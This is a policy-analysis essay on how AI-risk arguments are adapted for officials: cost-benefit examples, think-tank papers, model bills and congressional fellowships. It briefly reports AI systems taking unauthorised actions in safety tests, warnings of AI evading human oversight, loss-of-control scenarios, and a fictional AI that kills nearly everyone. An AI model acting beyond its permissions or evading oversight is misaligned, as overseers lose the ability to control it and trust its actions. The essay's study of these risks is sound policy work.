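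- **The spread of estimates.** The range of 1% to 40% is in an annex, and the only percentage on the first page is 0.3%. A hurried reader might take that for the government's estimate of the risk.
- **The extreme outcome.** It gets one paragraph and no place in the calculation.

The link between danger and usefulness can change the answer. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the safer one, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.2% and companies report honestly, so the duty cuts it by 18%. In the more dangerous one, the chance is 1.8%, but companies are racing and hide their problems, so the duty cuts it by only 2%. The average chance is 1% and the average cut is a tenth, which suggests a benefit of £100 million a year. The real expected benefit is much smaller:

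0.5 × (0.2% × 18%) + 0.5 × (1.8% × 2%) = 0.036%
0.036% × £100 billion = £36 million a year

The duty is still worthwhile, but only just. An official who suspects that the duty would be least effective when the danger is greatest should warn the minister in the discussion.

In return, the minister gets things that Carlsmith never set out to provide. The proposal has a date, a cost and an owner, the head of AI incidents, who will have to explain it if it goes wrong. Others can also challenge its claims. Companies can dispute the £22 million using their own accounts, and in three years an auditor can count the reports and work out what the duty actually cost. Nobody will be able to check directly whether the duty cut the risk by a tenth, but if the department received no useful reports, that would strongly suggest it hadn't.

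### A short version that misleads

The same official could have written this instead, and it would have been even quicker to read:

> Experts put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 5%. More than 10,000 AI safety incidents have already occurred. A reporting duty would cut this risk by a tenth for just £30 million a year. You can do nothing, license every AI company or, as we recommend, create a reporting duty.

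Every number in it has a source or appears in the official's own calculation, so a colleague who only checks whether the figures exist might approve it. A reviewer who asks "Says who?" about each number would quickly find the problems. The "experts" are one researcher, who later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His original 5% estimate covered the period to 2070, but it appears next to a yearly cost. It was also the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which could happen without everyone dying.

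The worst mistake is in the words "this risk". The official assumed that reporting would cut the chance of a £100 billion disaster by a tenth, then applied the same cut to the chance of extinction without any reason to think reporting would reduce both equally. A reviewer can catch this by writing out what "risk" means each time the word appears.

The reviewer should also check for missing options. This submission leaves out voluntary reporting, so the minister has to choose between two extremes and the official's favourite. The longer version says the voluntary scheme might be better value, and a minister who first learned that in a parliamentary debate would have good reason to be angry.

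### Arguments that don't fit on two pages

A proposal to halt the development of more powerful AI is much harder to condense this way. The official could cut most of Carlsmith's premises because incident reports are useful even if the premises are false. A halt would justify the enormous sacrifice it requires only if most of the premises are true or a similar argument holds. The minister would have to judge the whole argument, so it can't go in an annex.

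The break-even method breaks down too. Suppose a halt cost Britain £20 billion a year and halved the risk. If officials count only a £100 billion disaster, the chance would have to be above 40% a year, and the proposal looks absurd:

£20 billion ÷ (0.5 × £100 billion) = 0.4

Now suppose they count the deaths of all 69 million or so people in Britain, at about £7 million each, roughly the $9 million that American regulators used for a life in the car case. The loss comes to about £480 trillion, and the halt pays if the yearly chance of extinction is above about 1 in 12,000:

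£20 billion ÷ (0.5 × £480 trillion) = 0.00008

The answer depends almost entirely on whether officials count extinction, and they can't use the calculation to decide whether they should. If they do count it, the £30 million reporting duty would be worth its cost even if it cut a 1 in 1.6 million risk by only a tenth. Nearly any cheap proposal would pass that test, so the test wouldn't help a minister choose between them.

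The Treasury's methods work best for comparing modest changes with business as usual. A 2025 review of the Green Book, partly about investment in Britain's regions, found "challenges in assessing transformational change", according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. A worldwide halt to AI development would be a far bigger change than regional investment. It would need the agreement of the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so a British official couldn't give it a reliable cost or date.

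An advocate of a halt can still find smaller decisions that fit a two-page submission, such as whether to fund research into how countries could check that others had stopped. The advocate should tell the official that the research is a step towards a halt, so that the minister knows what they are being asked to start.

Arguments about whose interests count are just as difficult. The Treasury values a policy by its effects on UK residents. Some people worry about AI mainly for the sake of people who might live centuries from now, and Carlsmith thinks that advanced AI systems may deserve moral concern. An official can't count benefits to either group without first getting ministers to change whose benefits count, and that would take a public argument much longer than two pages.

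## How research groups and government institutes changed their documents

Few officials would put that much work into translating a long argument from outside government, so several AI safety groups have started writing documents that governments can use directly, from policy briefs to draft laws. Government institutes have also found ways to report on AI risk without giving a p(doom).

### From 19 requests to three

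The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is the British think tank that published the count of 10,000 incidents in the worked example. One of its early papers, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), is a 51-page report on "extreme risks", such as disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. It begins with praise from seven public figures, including a former defence secretary. The summary then describes how Britain founded the National Health Service after the Second World War, and argues that Covid-19 offered a similar chance to rebuild.

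No submission would start like that, but the report already had much of what an official needs. A table in the summary lists 19 recommendations. Ten are costed, at a total of about £53 million a year plus a £3 million prize. The costed items in the AI chapter total only £2.3 million a year, for tracking AI progress, bringing experts into government and testing the security of AI systems.

The report has little of the forum style. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from any cause in the next hundred years appears in a box, without his reasoning. The AI chapter gives no probability of disaster. It follows the chapter on biological threats and covers misuse, accidents and social disruption before human-level AI with the wrong goals.

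CLTR's later papers covered less ground. It wrote the next one (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) with a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The paper covered only AI and began with its summary and recommendations. It grouped risks by whether they arise while a company designs and trains a system, soon after release, or in the longer term (CMS Law-Now, *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem*, 2023). An official can match policies to each stage.

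By 2024 CLTR was asking one department to fill a specific gap, the lack of a reporting system for AI incidents. Shaffer Shane pointed out that authorities in aviation and medicine already collect and investigate failures. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, his paper made three recommendations and warned that the technology department could miss several kinds of incident. Government Technology's *Government needs AI incident reporting system, says think tank* gives an example that any minister would understand, in which a government AI system wrongly takes away someone's benefits.

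In September 2025, CLTR turned its attention to AI emergencies. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes CLTR's warning that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". TIME reported that CLTR wanted officials to be able to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to an AI model in an emergency.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
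| Subject | Extreme risks, mainly pandemics and AI | AI failures that nobody reports | AI emergencies |
| Requests | 19, to many parts of government | Three, about incident reporting | New emergency powers |
| Danger named first | Biological threats | AI systems that fail in unexpected ways | Damage to essential services such as power |

A minister can say yes more easily to the later papers, because each proposes one kind of action. But they explain less about why CLTR worries about AI. In Government Technology's account of the 2024 paper, "misaligned agents" come after bias and discrimination.

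Papers for officials can be long. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a 61-page report on how to prepare for AI systems that escape human control. It was published by RAND, an American research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. RAND already knew how to write for government when it took up this subject, which had come from the safety community. CLTR's founders, by contrast, brought such subjects to government and had to fit them into government papers. Like RAND, the Georgetown research centre CSET wrote for policymakers from the start. Its 2024 paper on incident reporting opens with a gap in US policy and then lists its objectives.

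### Consultation responses and testimony

Governments often ask the public for comments before they decide on a policy. A response to one of these consultations reaches officials who are already working on the subject, so the writer doesn't have to find a reason for them to act now.

In October 2023, Thomas Larsen sent three pages to a committee that advised the US government on AI (Larsen, 2023). He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied Congress and had no connection to the Center for AI Safety, where Wasil worked. Larsen wrote that there was "a significant chance" of AI systems threatening national security within three to ten years, but admitted that earlier forecasts had been wrong in both directions. He asked for a register of advanced chips, licences for the most advanced AI models and international cooperation.

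Larsen linked to research papers and news reports, but also to Wikipedia and an Alignment Forum post. The last two would be of little use to an official who had to defend the source of a claim. Larsen also gave no costs and no weaker options to compare with licensing.

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) was much more alarming and detailed. The White House had asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. ControlAI began with the goals in President Trump's own executive order and said that America could safely build many kinds of AI. It then compared artificial general intelligence to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* and warned that "we will all be dead". Finally, it described how Congress could turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, with commissioners from both parties, fees from companies and three kinds of licence.

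Two of the licences depend on computing power. A company would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a data centre would need one if it could do more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second. An official can check how these fit together:

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or about three years

A data centre at the lower limit would have to run at full capacity for three years to train a model that needs a licence. ControlAI may have intended this, because a company could combine several small centres, but a data centre owner would certainly ask about it. Nobody can check the claim "we will all be dead" with a similar calculation.

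The government didn't take the advice. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, left it inside the Commerce Department and gave it no licensing power.

Testimony to lawmakers allows more background. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, the well-known Berkeley AI professor gave a Senate subcommittee a short history of AI going back to the 1950s and a long explanation of how chatbots work. He mentioned extinction in the fifth of his summary's six points, after the "enormous" benefits of safe AI. He gave no probability there, but he followed the warning with a proposal any legislator could understand, which was to take AI systems off the market if they break basic safety rules.

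### Model bills

A model bill is a draft law that an outside group writes for lawmakers to adopt or borrow from. CAIP published one in April 2024. Under the bill, private auditors would check the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office could block a release if it wasn't satisfied with the audit. The bill also covered details that a policy paper can skip. For example, a wholesaler who sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales, and groups of people could sue over an AI disaster only if they had lost at least $1 billion.

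A year later CAIP rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to government. CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought a worldwide halt to superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits. But when his team raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, while talking about audits got them invited back. ControlAI had a very different experience in Britain, and neither group ran a controlled comparison.

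CAIP also changed the order of the dangers it listed. Larsen's 2023 paper discussed AI systems that pursue the wrong goals before it discussed weapons. In 2025 Green-Lowe put bioweapons first, then an explosion in AI abilities, then a gradual loss of human power. He was writing on an effective altruism forum to donors, who probably needed less persuading about the last two dangers than Congress did.

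ControlAI's draft law for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is far harsher. It would make developing superintelligence, deliberately or recklessly, a crime punishable by up to life in prison. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do rather than by how clever it is, which a court would find hard to judge. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This is close to Carlsmith's fear that humanity will lose power to AI, but the bill omits his six premises.

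Putting an argument into a bill also makes its consequences easier to see. The draft would ban attempts to automate AI research, which ControlAI says the leading companies intend to do. If a company's work made an AI system materially better at hacking, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The company could then be charged with recklessness, even if it sold the system to banks to test their security.

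A bill also needs the careful checking that a department's lawyers would give it. In ControlAI's draft, the penalty for ignoring safety precautions refers to section 13(7), which sets out when the minister is to review an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. This is easy to fix in a draft, but the same mistake in a finished law could ruin a prosecution.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

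CAIP shut down in mid-2025 because it had run out of money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also reported. It had started two years earlier with four volunteers who had no political experience, and averaged about six full-time staff. The group held 406 meetings with congressional offices. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, one of which made a safety office more powerful. None of the bills passed. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the three offices because that would break Washington's unwritten rules.

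A former employee was more critical in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, writing that CAIP had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about how to do its job. The author partly blames funders, who demand more of advocates than of researchers because they worry that bad advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue. The author estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and says "we don't really know" whether CAIP's work made a difference.

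This makes CAIP a poor test of whether model bills work. A funder could have turned it down because of its management, and Congress passed very little on any subject while it existed. But CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reports that the group finished estimating the total cost of its bill only in its last normal week, though a lawmaker's staff would probably have asked about that at the first meeting.

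### Dated stories and several futures

Larsen later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which presents the argument for AI risk as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and Scott Alexander helped with the writing. In the story, a fictional American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. Readers can choose an ending in which the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone, or one in which it slows down and keeps control.

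Unlike Carlsmith's premises, a story shows officials which people would have to make which decisions, and when. This one also reached Vice President J.D. Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. But when they discussed a pause, Vance worried that China would carry on. He evidently understood the race in the story but did not conclude that America should leave it.

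The dates can mislead. The writers said 2027 was roughly their most likely year for human-level AI, and their median was later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that human-level AI arrives in another year or never. Each extra event, such as the theft by China, also makes the whole story less likely, although the detail can make it more convincing. This is the opposite problem to the multiple-stage fallacy.

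In *AI Preparedness*, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested 20 policy options against five possible AI futures. They also rated each option for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and their website lets readers filter the options by who would have to carry them out. An official can therefore find a policy that works in several futures without first deciding which one is most likely. However, a policy that does reasonably well in all five may be far too weak for the worst one.

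### Disagreements and counts

The International AI Safety Report has to describe AI risk in terms that experts from many countries can accept. Yoshua Bengio leads the work, and the second edition came out in February 2026 with contributions from over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). The report summarises research and doesn't recommend particular policies.

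It also doesn't average the experts' opinions into one probability. The first edition, from January 2025, reported that some experts thought losing control of AI in the next several years was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. An official can quote this without picking a side, and readers are less likely to mistake one researcher's estimate of 5% for the view of the whole field.

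But the word "some" could mean three experts or 300. American intelligence analysts would read "likely" as 55% to 80%, but "implausible" isn't on their scale. The 2022 forecasting tournament gave medians and quartiles, so readers could see how the answers were spread. The International AI Safety Report could give the same figures from a survey of its contributors, though governments might then argue about who should be surveyed.

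The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, can avoid some of this by counting what happens in its tests. The 19 unauthorised actions in the worked example, for instance, came from 10 of 122 test runs.

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2% of runs

The share of runs with at least one action is lower than 19 out of 122, or almost 16%, because some runs had more than one. With so few runs, chance could also have changed the result a good deal. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between about 4% and 14%.

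The institute's figure is much more useful to an official than CLTR's 10,000 incidents, because the institute also said how many runs had no such action. Nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident while the news outlets were collecting those incidents. But the institute's figure doesn't measure how likely an AI system is to misbehave in a bank or a hospital, because testers often choose difficult situations to see what goes wrong and may give systems more freedom than a customer would.

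Other people can use these results in their own arguments. A submission to MPs about a cyber security bill, published by UK Parliament, cites a page and a chart from the institute's December 2025 report on AI trends, so any MP who doubts the claim can look up the chart.

### Wording that reached the statute book

It is hard to prove that a paper changed a law, though numbers are easier to trace than phrases. Officials rarely say where they got a phrase, and several groups usually ask for the same thing.

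The best example is a threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a long paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. The paper suggested that governments could treat any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ calculations as potentially dangerous. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, and had contributed to CLTR's AI chapter two years earlier. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made companies report models above that threshold. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but California put the same number in its law on advanced AI later that year.

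The order's drafters may have reached the number on their own, since it was round and just above the figure for the largest models of the time. But the paper had at least offered something a drafter could copy without rewriting the argument around it.

In two other cases the link is clearer but the result is smaller. Green-Lowe says that a letter from Representative Tom Kean to AI companies echoed the wording of a CAIP survey for election candidates. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, but most bills from backbenchers never become law.

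Sobel also brought back the probabilities that the bill leaves out. According to UnHerd (2026), he said that AI company bosses give their technology a 10% to 25% chance of killing everyone. But at least one well-known estimate in that range, Dario Amodei's 25%, was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. A civil servant checking a minister's speech should have caught this difference.

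Sobel had also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency. TechRound reports that 11 MPs and ControlAI backed it. The powers resemble those CLTR asked for in September 2025, but the idea is too obvious to credit to either group without more evidence.

### Did the central worry get lost?

Some advocates think officials consider these papers because the papers leave out what matters most. Examples from Congress give this view some support. Green-Lowe says that in two congressional reports on AI, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. A group of senators led by Mitt Romney turned a two-page framework into a bill within eight months, but the bill covered only the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction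 and left out AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

CLTR's *Future Proof* had 51 pages and still put pandemics first, with unaligned human-level AI near the end of its list of AI risks, so lack of space can't be the only reason papers used this order.

The worry has also returned under the name "loss of control". The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, covered it after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, tried to make the term more precise in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which sorts events into three degrees of severity. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience, and the most serious includes extinction. This lets an official start with an event a department could plausibly face next year.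 But a department that has prepared only for the mildest kind may wrongly report that it is ready for loss of control.

So far, few measures can be traced to the shorter papers, although their defenders usually argue that they win measures longer arguments couldn't. Two years after CLTR asked for incident reporting, Britain still had no general legal duty on AI developers to report serious incidents. The bills CAIP edited failed. ControlAI, which never softened its message, has a bill in Parliament but no law. The 10²⁶ threshold is the measure that can most plausibly be traced to a safety paper, and that paper was neither short nor mainly about extinction. An advocate who wants to influence a law would probably do better to copy that paper's precision than to worry about length.

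## Policy fellowships and staff placements

Some organisations pay for specialists to work inside government for a year or two. A specialist in a senator's office can help write a bill, while outsiders like the Center for AI Policy have to persuade someone in the office to accept their edits. One of the main American schemes began with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Critics of the scheme think it gives one rich donor too much influence over which AI risks Congress worries about.

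### From application to office

Horizon, a non-profit in Washington, placed more than 80 specialists in government offices and think tanks between 2022 and early 2026. It was then preparing another 35, its largest group so far, according to a job advert, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*. Its fellows have worked in the White House, the Commerce and State departments, congressional committees and think tanks such as RAND. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the timetable for the next group:

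| Stage | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | August to November 2026 | Applicants answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and do a short paid work test |
| Training | January to March 2027 | Fellows study part-time and online how the government works and how to write memos, then spend a weekend in Washington |
| Matching | April to May 2027 | Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews |
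| Placement | From spring or summer 2027 | The office directs the work and Horizon pays the salary |

Most fellows get more than one offer. The standard fellowship pays $130,000 and lasts a year, though the fellow may be able to extend it. Junior fellows get six months at an annual rate of $78,000, and a new senior grade pays at least $190,000. Junior fellows can now go only to think tanks. Charlie Mlcek explains in Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* that he went straight from an economics degree to a House committee, which the current rule would probably have prevented.

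The standard salary for Horizon's fellows was $105,000 in 2023. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Pay has since risen by about a quarter, so some offices may struggle to match it when a fellowship ends. Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, but this doesn't show how many stayed in government, because the figure could include jobs at think tanks.

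TechCongress is older and places people only in Congress. Its founder, Travis Moore, was once a congressional staffer who had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big tech company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress has now placed about 140 people. Its page *Where They're Serving* reports that it wanted 20 fellows for 2026 and placed 15. These fellows advise House and Senate offices on subjects such as AI, export controls and energy. Earlier fellows worked for leaders of both parties, including Nancy Pelosi and John Thune.

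LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman funded the launch of TechCongress. By 2023 the program had stopped taking corporate money and relied on charities such as the Ford and Knight foundations.

Britain has relied more on hiring. The government set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Hogarth has said that when he arrived that June, the technology department had only one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. His early recruits included Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and earlier helped found GovAI, the research group where Anderljung worked. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

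The government exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits to attract people who could earn more elsewhere, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The technology department also takes people from industry on year-long secondments. Because the state pays the institute's staff, their jobs don't depend on outside donors. The institute still has to decide whom to hire, and critics complained in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism dominated British work on advanced AI.

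### What the office does to a fellow's writing

Before he started Horizon, Zwetsloot helped to recruit staff for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He thought it was risky to hire people who knew a great deal about AI but had never worked in policy, and he often found it easier to hire someone from policy and teach them the basics of AI. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that engineers and government hiring managers each have their own "culture and language", and that Horizon's main job is to translate between them.

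The Horizon Institute for Public Service's newsletter gives an idea of the language it wants people to learn. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains the executive order and national security memorandum on AI that the White House issued in mid-2026. It goes through the government office by office, explaining, for example, that the Treasury will run a clearing house for software flaws that AI finds, and that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models fall under the new rules. It includes very little about how dangerous AI might become.

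Some habits common on LessWrong remain. The list of offices opens with "Caveats: Presented with lots of uncertainty", which is an epistemic status in words any official would understand. Horizon calls it "very much an open question" whether the Commerce Department's AI testing centre will keep its role, where a forum writer might have put the chance at 40%.

Fellows also lose control over what they work on. Victoria Houed wanted to work on consumer protection when she applied to TechCongress in 2019, but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a bill to extend broadband and an antitrust report about digital markets. She told Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, that she had known only what she saw in the news. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), she says that party leadership, committee seats and length of service "matter more than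 whether or not you have good ideas."

Another fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, had briefed congressional staff for a think tank before his fellowship. He said it "felt odd" to recommend policies without having worked in Congress. He then spent a year with the Senate's small business committee, working on proposals to renew a research programme for small companies. Neither he nor Houed describes trying to convince a lawmaker of a broad theory about technology.

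Suppose a fellow thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and she is writing a memo for her senator, who has to vote on an amendment about testing AI models. The aide who supervises her wants to know what the amendment would change, who opposes it and whether it contradicts anything the senator has said. Her estimate doesn't help with any of those questions, so the aide will probably cut it. If she worked in an agency, reviewers would probably cut it during clearance. Her beliefs may still affect the memo, because she decides which experts to phone and which risk to mention first.

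Offices rarely publish fellows' memos, so outsiders can't compare what someone wrote before and after a placement. The training, the supervision and these accounts suggest that fellows learn to write like officials, but they don't show whether fellows change their minds about AI.

### Politico's reports

Politico made Horizon well known in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, and more than a dozen were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators to develop AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to require AI companies to have licences, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

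Some critics thought this was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the guide to reasoning transparency, worked for Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funders have policy interests or draft laws that might benefit those funders.

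Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from biased systems, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped to write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might turn its attention to AI only once, and that if it focused on distant dangers, it would neglect present ones. Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in their readers' concerns, but a committee can take up fewer issues than a reader can worry about.

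Raji also thought licences would protect the biggest AI companies, because only they could afford to comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that licences for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare start-ups. Both could be right, because a start-up would escape the rules while its models were small, then face a large new cost just when it was ready to compete. Among the companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licences, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them because they looked like "picking winners."

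Other critics objected that the source of the fellows' money was hard to see. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Open Philanthropy used Horizon to mask its role. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only seemed independent. Fortune (2023) summed up the report by saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

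The word "covertly" is too strong, because Politico found several of the placements on Horizon's own website, which listed fellows and their backgrounds. It was harder to find out how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked.

In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, an effective altruist complained that the Politico article made effective altruism seem to extend "shadowy tendrils into government policy". A reader replied that it was still worth discussing whether effective altruism's funders caused problems by seeking influence inside AI companies.

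In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six of these fellows, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia covered about 35% of the cost. AAAS had sent scientists to work in government for 50 years, mostly with money from the government, foundations and non-profits. The idea for the AI fellows came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. AAAS said the companies couldn't choose the fellows or the offices. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the banking committee.

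### How Horizon and the offices answered

Zwetsloot said that Horizon doesn't push any policy, send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that applicants needn't hold any particular worldview.

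A fellowship can attract like-minded people without screening applicants for their views. Horizon has advertised its fellowship to LessWrong readers in *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* and on an effective altruism job board, which filed it under "Global catastrophic risks". It also recruits through university careers pages. If Horizon published an anonymous survey of what applicants and fellows believe about AI, outsiders could see whether one group dominates.

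The fellows' work was more varied than the criticism implied. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who checked AI tools for fairness, studied technology infrastructure in Africa and helped run the government's free home Covid test program. But he chose those examples himself, and the critics cared most about the fellows in Senate offices.

On independence, Horizon says it refuses donors who want a specific policy outcome, and that it takes no corporate or government money. Its accounts leave a gap, however. According to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its two largest gifts in 2024 came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable:

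$7.53 million + $3.40 million = $10.93 million

Both organisations manage money that other people have set aside for charity, so the filings list the manager and not the original donor. This is legal and common, but it means officials can't tell from them who ultimately pays a fellow working in their office. Horizon could make this clear by publishing a list of its large donors.

The offices mostly replied that they were in charge. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said its fellow advanced the committee's own priorities. Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions but wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on licences.

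The other reply was that Congress badly needs people who understand technology. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 750 reports in 23 years. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed". Moore argued that fellows who understand technology can better resist company lobbyists.

These two replies partly conflict. If nobody else in the office understands AI, the senior aides can check whether a fellow's memo is clear and politically sensible, but not whether its technical claims are right. An office can partly fix this by sending the claims to someone with different funding. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has a science and technology team of more than 100 people who could check the claims.

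Stretton's rule would be hard to apply to Horizon. Open Philanthropy has views on most of AI policy, so the rule would keep Horizon's fellows away from the subject they came to work on. A narrower rule would be easier to follow. Offices could disclose a fellow's funders and recent employers, and keep the fellow off any bill that mainly affects one of those employers.

### The dispute up to late 2026

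By 2025, people who wanted fewer rules were also attacking AI safety groups. In October, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was criticizing the company, not the fellowships, but his complaint resembled Raji's. Raji thought safety rules would entrench the big companies and leave present harms unaddressed, while Sacks thought they would entrench Anthropic and hurt start-ups. An official who hears the charge of "regulatory capture" should therefore ask which rules the critic would prefer.

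Horizon kept working with the government during these attacks. In mid-2026 it launched a faster scheme to place experienced people in the executive branch, which was short of staff who could deal with AI and cyberattacks. The government had also started its own version in 2025, the Tech Force programme, which brings technologists into federal agencies for a limited time. The 2026 memorandum ordered a "reserve" of outside AI experts whom the government could call on.

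The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre think tank, now also runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for staff in Congress and the administration. In 2023 its executive director, Zach Graves, told Bordelon that it was "almost certainly" unethical for a foundation to attach Google's and Facebook's names to congressional fellows. He accepted other outside fellowships as a stopgap. In 2026 FAI and Horizon jointly ran a workshop for people who want to work in AI policy (Horizon Institute for Public Service, *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop*, 2026).

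The shortage of staff remained. Samuel Hammond of FAI told Transformer that congressional staff kept coming to him because their boss wanted to "do something on AI" but had given them no other direction. Companies readily offer direction through lobbying, on which Meta spent $26 million in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Horizon's two large gifts in 2024 exceeded Anthropic and OpenAI's combined total, but it spends its money on training and salaries, not lobbying.

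Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks private fellowships do some good, especially if they persuade people to stay. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself?" One member, Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, was recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff in October 2026, for the next Congress. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Irwin (2026) reports that no other House member appeared to employ anyone who works only on AI.

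### Writing, access or money?

A Horizon fellow gets a salary, lessons in memo writing and a placement in an office together. If offices with fellows do more about AI than offices without them, we can't tell which of the three caused the difference. The offices that ask for a fellow are probably also more interested in AI to begin with.

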